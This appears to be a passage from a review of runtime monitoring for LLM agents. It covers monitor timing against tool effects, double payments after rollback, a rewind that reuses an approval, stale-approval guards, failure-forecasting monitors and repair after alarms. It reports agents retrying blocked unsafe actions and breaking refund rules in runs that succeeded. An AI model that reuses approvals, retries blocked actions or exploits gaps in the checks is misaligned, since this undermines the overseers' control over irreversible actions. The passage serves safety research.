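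Holding only the state-changing calls keeps much of the gain in speed. With large cloud models, the system was 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast as a conventional agent, with a minor loss of accuracy. With small models trained for the task, it was 1.6 to 2.2 times as fast. A monitor can also run while the system waits for the commit point. If the user speaks for another three seconds after the model has written a call, a 3.2-second check delays the action by 0.2 seconds.

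### Slow tools and cancellation

A tool's action may take effect long before the tool returns, so a slow tool doesn't necessarily give a monitor more time to interrupt. If a bank moves the money after 0.1 seconds and sends its confirmation after 3 seconds, an alarm between those times is too late to stop the transfer, even though the agent is still waiting.

The monitor has to stop a tool call before its effect becomes final. If the effect becomes final c seconds after the call starts and stopping the call takes d seconds, the alarm has to come less than c − d seconds after the start. The table gives this deadline for three invented tools, with d = 0.2.

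| Tool | Reports back after | Effect final after | Latest useful alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate bank transfer | 3 s | 0.1 s | 0.1 s before the call starts |
| Transfer that waits in a queue | 3 s | 3 s | 2.8 s after the call starts |
| Email with a ten-second recall period | 0.1 s | 10 s | 9.8 s after the call starts |

The agent sees the same delay for both transfers, but only the queued transfer gives the monitor time to act after the call has started. The email tool returns almost immediately and leaves the monitor the most time to act.

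Cancelling a tool call also requires stopping it at the outside service. In Hooper and colleagues' system, when the model removes a search that has already run, the system discards the result before the model sees it. This keeps outdated information out of the model's reasoning but does not undo the search.

### Restoring the agent does not undo the payment

Rolling back text restores everything that matters if nobody has seen it, but rolling back an agent restores only its memory and perhaps its files, not the outside world. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to pay Bob $500. The agent creates a random reference number and completes the transfer. A confirmation service that Bob controls then returns a faulty reply, which crashes the agent. The software restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer, so it pays again with a new reference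 number. The bank treats this as a separate payment, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

Ordinary programs avoid paying twice by sending the same reference number when they retry, which lets the bank recognise the duplicate. A language model may write a different number when it retries, even at temperature zero. Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank and a coding agent running on Qwen3-32B. The agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten without one. They also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that guarantees a tool call takes effect exactly once.

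Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also bring back a permission it has already used. In another of their examples, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent carries it out. An employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval and tells it to delete a different customer's data. The second deletion succeeded in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the server kept a list of used approvals.

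A monitor that responds to alarms by restoring the agent to an earlier step can cause such a duplicate. If a false alarm comes one step after a correct payment and the system goes back two steps, the agent may pay again. Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of every irreversible call outside the agent. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with the log. If the call has the same purpose as an earlier one, the agent would get the stored reply without the tool running again. If it has a different purpose, the system would block it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. They haven't built or tested this yet, and the comparing model could make mistakes.

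### When an approval goes out of date

Holding a call creates a different problem, because the facts can change between the check and the action. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, using 16 operations on a PostgreSQL database, such as deleting a file or granting a role. In one, an agent is about to publish a saved copy of some data because the copy has passed validation. Before the write, someone may withdraw the validation, which makes the action unsafe, or only add an audit note, which doesn't affect its safety.

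The experiment made a change at the worst possible moment for each type of guard. The middle column shows unsafe actions as a share of all trials, and the last column shows the share of harmless changes that led the guard to block a safe action.

| Guard | Unsafe actions | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% |
| Check first, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% |
| Block after any change in the system | 0% | 100% |
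| Block if the record has changed | 0% | 80% |
| Recheck the safety conditions as part of the write | 0% | 0% |

A separate check was no better than none when the change fell between the check and the write. In a second test, where changes arrived at random times, agents that used a separate check acted unsafely in at most 0.2% of attempts, because the gap was usually shorter than a millisecond. Agents that paused for 0.3 seconds and then wrote without any check acted unsafely in 66% of attempts at the setting with the most frequent harmful changes. A judge that takes 3.2 seconds, or a person who takes ten minutes, leaves far more time for the facts to change than a quick rule does, so the system should recheck the facts when it runs the action. The recheck took a median of 0.19 ms in this database.

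The perfect score in the last row covers only the conditions that the researchers had listed. When they added five unlisted dangers, including an approval that expires before the agent grants the role, the condition check missed all five. The guard that looks for a changed record caught the expired approval but missed two dangers recorded elsewhere in the database, such as a used-up quota.

The guard must also take its record of the earlier state from the software, not from the model. When it relied on the version number in the model's proposal, 4.9% of actions were unsafe, because some models often wrote the wrong number. No actions were unsafe when it used the number the software had recorded.

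A blocked agent may try the same action again. Agents repeated the unsafe action after 48.2% of blocks when they were told only that the record had changed and were shown an outdated copy of it. The rate was 1.6% when the message identified the condition that had failed and gave its current value.

### Warnings over a whole run

Checks on single calls can't detect a task that slowly goes wrong through a series of valid actions. Monitors for this problem follow the whole run and count in steps. A step is one decision by the model, usually with a tool call, and its result.

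*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a monitor on runs from four agent benchmarks, labeled only by whether each run succeeded. After each step, a small neural network estimates the probability that the run will end in failure within a chosen number of further steps. In one example, an agent failed to restore a phone's picture messaging because it repeated the same repairs without changing the network mode. The monitor fired at step 13, and the run ended at step 20.

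The threshold was set to flag at most 10% of successful runs, and the actual share was usually close to that. Averaged over the forecasting ranges, the monitor flagged between 56.1% and 93.0% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. The table compares the shortest range, failure within three steps, with a forecast of failure at any time. Huang and colleagues report the lead as a share of the run, counting missed failures as zero. The leads in steps given here are approximate because they are that share multiplied by the average length of all runs.

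| Benchmark | Average run | Flagged, within 3 steps | Lead | Flagged, any time | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 9.3 steps | 51% | 0.3 steps | 66% | 3.7 steps |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 15.5 steps | 100% | 2.6 steps | 88% | 8.6 steps |
| SkillsBench (mixed tasks) | 32.4 steps | 74% | 1.9 steps | 70% | 18 steps |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 36.9 steps | 96% | 8.3 steps | 88% | 23 steps |

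Leads of several steps are long compared with the fraction of a second it takes to stop a response. Other trained monitors also flagged many failures, but mostly just before the end of the run. Their average lead was 3% to 12% of the run, versus 15% to 39% for this monitor.

The longest leads may come partly from the monitor recognising the task. Every task in the test data also occurs in the training data, so a monitor could learn which tasks usually fail and raise an alarm at the first step. The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 had a similar weakness because it assessed mostly the prompt. Huang and colleagues haven't measured how well the monitor works on new tasks or agents.

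### Accuracy against earliness

A monitor can't fire early if the evidence of a failure appears late. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three large language models read failed conversations and agent runs from five datasets and rate how relevant each turn was to the failure. Only 4.7% to 11.3% of turns were rated high, and the first of these came, on average, 59% to 84% of the way through the run, depending on the dataset. In a 30-turn run, that would be around turn 18 to 25. The ratings were made with knowledge of the outcome, so these turns might be less informative to a live monitor.

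Baidya and colleagues let the operator choose how to balance accuracy and speed. Their monitor learns when to stop by maximising

J = α · accuracy − (1 − α) · delay

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the operator sets. Suppose an alarm 40% of the way through a run is right 70% of the time, and an alarm at 70% is right 80% of the time. If the delay is simply the completed share of the run, α = 0.9 gives 0.59 for the early alarm and 0.65 for the late one, so the monitor should wait. With α = 0.5 the values are 0.15 and 0.05, and it should fire early. The two options are equally good at α = 0.75. The same trained monitor can serve any setting.

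Early warning conflicted with accuracy in the results for customer-support conversations. An estimate based on the whole conversation rose early but was at most 69.5% accurate with a simple threshold. A signal built from the few most informative turns reached 89.0% but usually rose much later. A combination of the two reached 81.3% and offered the best range of trade-offs. Accuracy counts false alarms and missed failures equally, so an operator with a fixed limit on false alarms still has to calibrate the threshold separately.

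The monitor took 34 to 112 ms per decision, while GPT-5.2 took 2.9 to 3.8 seconds in the same role. If an agent keeps writing at 10 ms per token during the check, it produces about 3 to 11 tokens before the monitor finishes, compared with 290 to 380 before GPT-5.2 does. Baidya and colleagues did not test whether acting on the alarms keeps any runs from failing.

### Leads counted from the end of the run

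These leads are all measured back from the end of the run, but the damage often happens earlier. In one of the retail tasks that Huang and colleagues examined, a customer asked for both an exchange and a return, and preferred to exchange the boots if the agent couldn't do both. The agent tried the return first, which changed the order's status and blocked the exchange. An alarm after the return could still come several steps before the run ended, and would count as a useful warning under the published measure.

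A successful run can contain a harmful action. Huang and colleagues checked 265 successful retail runs against five rules, such as the rule that refunds must go to the original payment method or the customer's own gift card. In 21 of the runs, the agent broke at least one rule. A monitor trained only on final outcomes learns not to flag such runs.

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, use a more informative onset, the first critical error that the agent never corrected. They had a language model find this error and count every earlier step as healthy. In 80% of cases, the model's choice was within one step of the human reviewers' choice. If the onset is at step 9 of a 20-step run and the monitor fires at step 13, the alarm comes seven steps before the run ends but four steps after the onset.

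Even this onset can miss the first harmful action, because it leaves out errors that the agent corrects. An agent that emails a contract to the wrong person and then to the right one has completed its task, but the wrong person still has the contract. For irreversible actions, the operator needs to know how often the alarm comes before the call that does the damage. None of these tests measures that.

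### Alarms one step late, followed by repair

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) plants faults in live agent runs, so the onset is known. The monitor learns only from healthy runs. It tracks the text of each step, the model's uncertainty and details such as tool errors, and adds up unusual values with CUSUM. In the example traces, it fired one step after the fault began. A separate rule that checks whether a tool's reply has a permitted format fired within one step of the onset in 215 of the 218 runs it flagged.

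A one-step delay is short, but the faulty action has already run by then. Across several sets of runs, the monitor caught 48% to 100% of loops but at most 20% of cases in which a search returned the wrong document. It also has to be recalibrated for each model. When Dubey calibrated it on a Qwen model and used it on a Llama model, it flagged 75% of healthy runs and ranked runs no better than chance.

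A late alarm can still be useful if the system has not yet delivered the final answer. Dubey wrote fixed checks that recalculate the agent's total from the tool results and confirm that it made every required call. In one test, these checks caught 96% of failures and flagged none of the 63 correct runs. After an alarm, the system returned the agent to the last step at which it had gathered facts and let it continue. The table shows how many of 55 wrong runs this corrected, averaged over three attempts.

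| Instruction after going back | Runs corrected |
|---|---|
| None, just try again | 16% |
| Check your work again | 36% |
| The name of the check that failed | 45% |
| The failed check and the values it found | 36% |

Naming the failed check was the only instruction that clearly beat a plain retry after Dubey corrected for the number of comparisons. Giving the agent the values, which often included the correct total, helped no more than naming the check. Over all 120 runs, naming the check raised the success rate from 52% to 73% and added about one model call per run.

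Repeating a step was safe here because the tasks used mock tools and research searches. If an agent made a real payment between the checkpoint and the alarm, it could pay again after returning to the checkpoint. In a small test with five runs per fault, returning to the checkpoint fixed four of the five runs in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but a broken tool failed again after the retry. The best response to a loop was to end the run, which stopped it after 10 steps instead of 30.

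### Tokens spent after the first warning

When a run can do no lasting damage, the main benefit of a warning is less wasted computation. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much computation could be saved. A team of three agents attempted the 165 validation tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require research and tools. Simple rules raised a warning when the agents repeated an action, stopped finding new information or received several tool errors in a row.

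The agents produced no usable answer on 67 tasks, and 56 of those runs had triggered a warning. In those 56 runs, an average of 58.1% of the tokens came after the first warning. The share was 54.5% on the easiest tasks, 63.8% on the middle level and 46.8% on the hardest. Middle-level runs averaged about 9,700 tokens, so if the failed runs were of typical length, roughly 6,200 tokens came after the warning. The 19 tokens that a model writes during a 200 ms stop are negligible by comparison.

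Stopping every run at its first warning would also have ended some runs that gave a usable answer. Warnings occurred in 83 runs, including 27 of the 98 with a usable answer, or about 28%. Only 12 of the 30 usable answers that the team checked were correct. Li and colleagues therefore recommend using a warning to change the agents' approach, not to stop the run automatically.

In a pilot with 10 middle-level tasks, agents had to vary their search after a loop warning and open a source after a warning about missing evidence. Eight of the 10 runs produced a usable answer, compared with 53 of 86 before. At the earlier success rate, 10 runs would produce at least eight usable answers about 20% of the time by chance. Among failed runs, the share of tokens after the first warning fell from 63.8% to 30.4%, but only one of the pilot's two failed runs triggered a warning, so the 30.4% comes from a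 single run.
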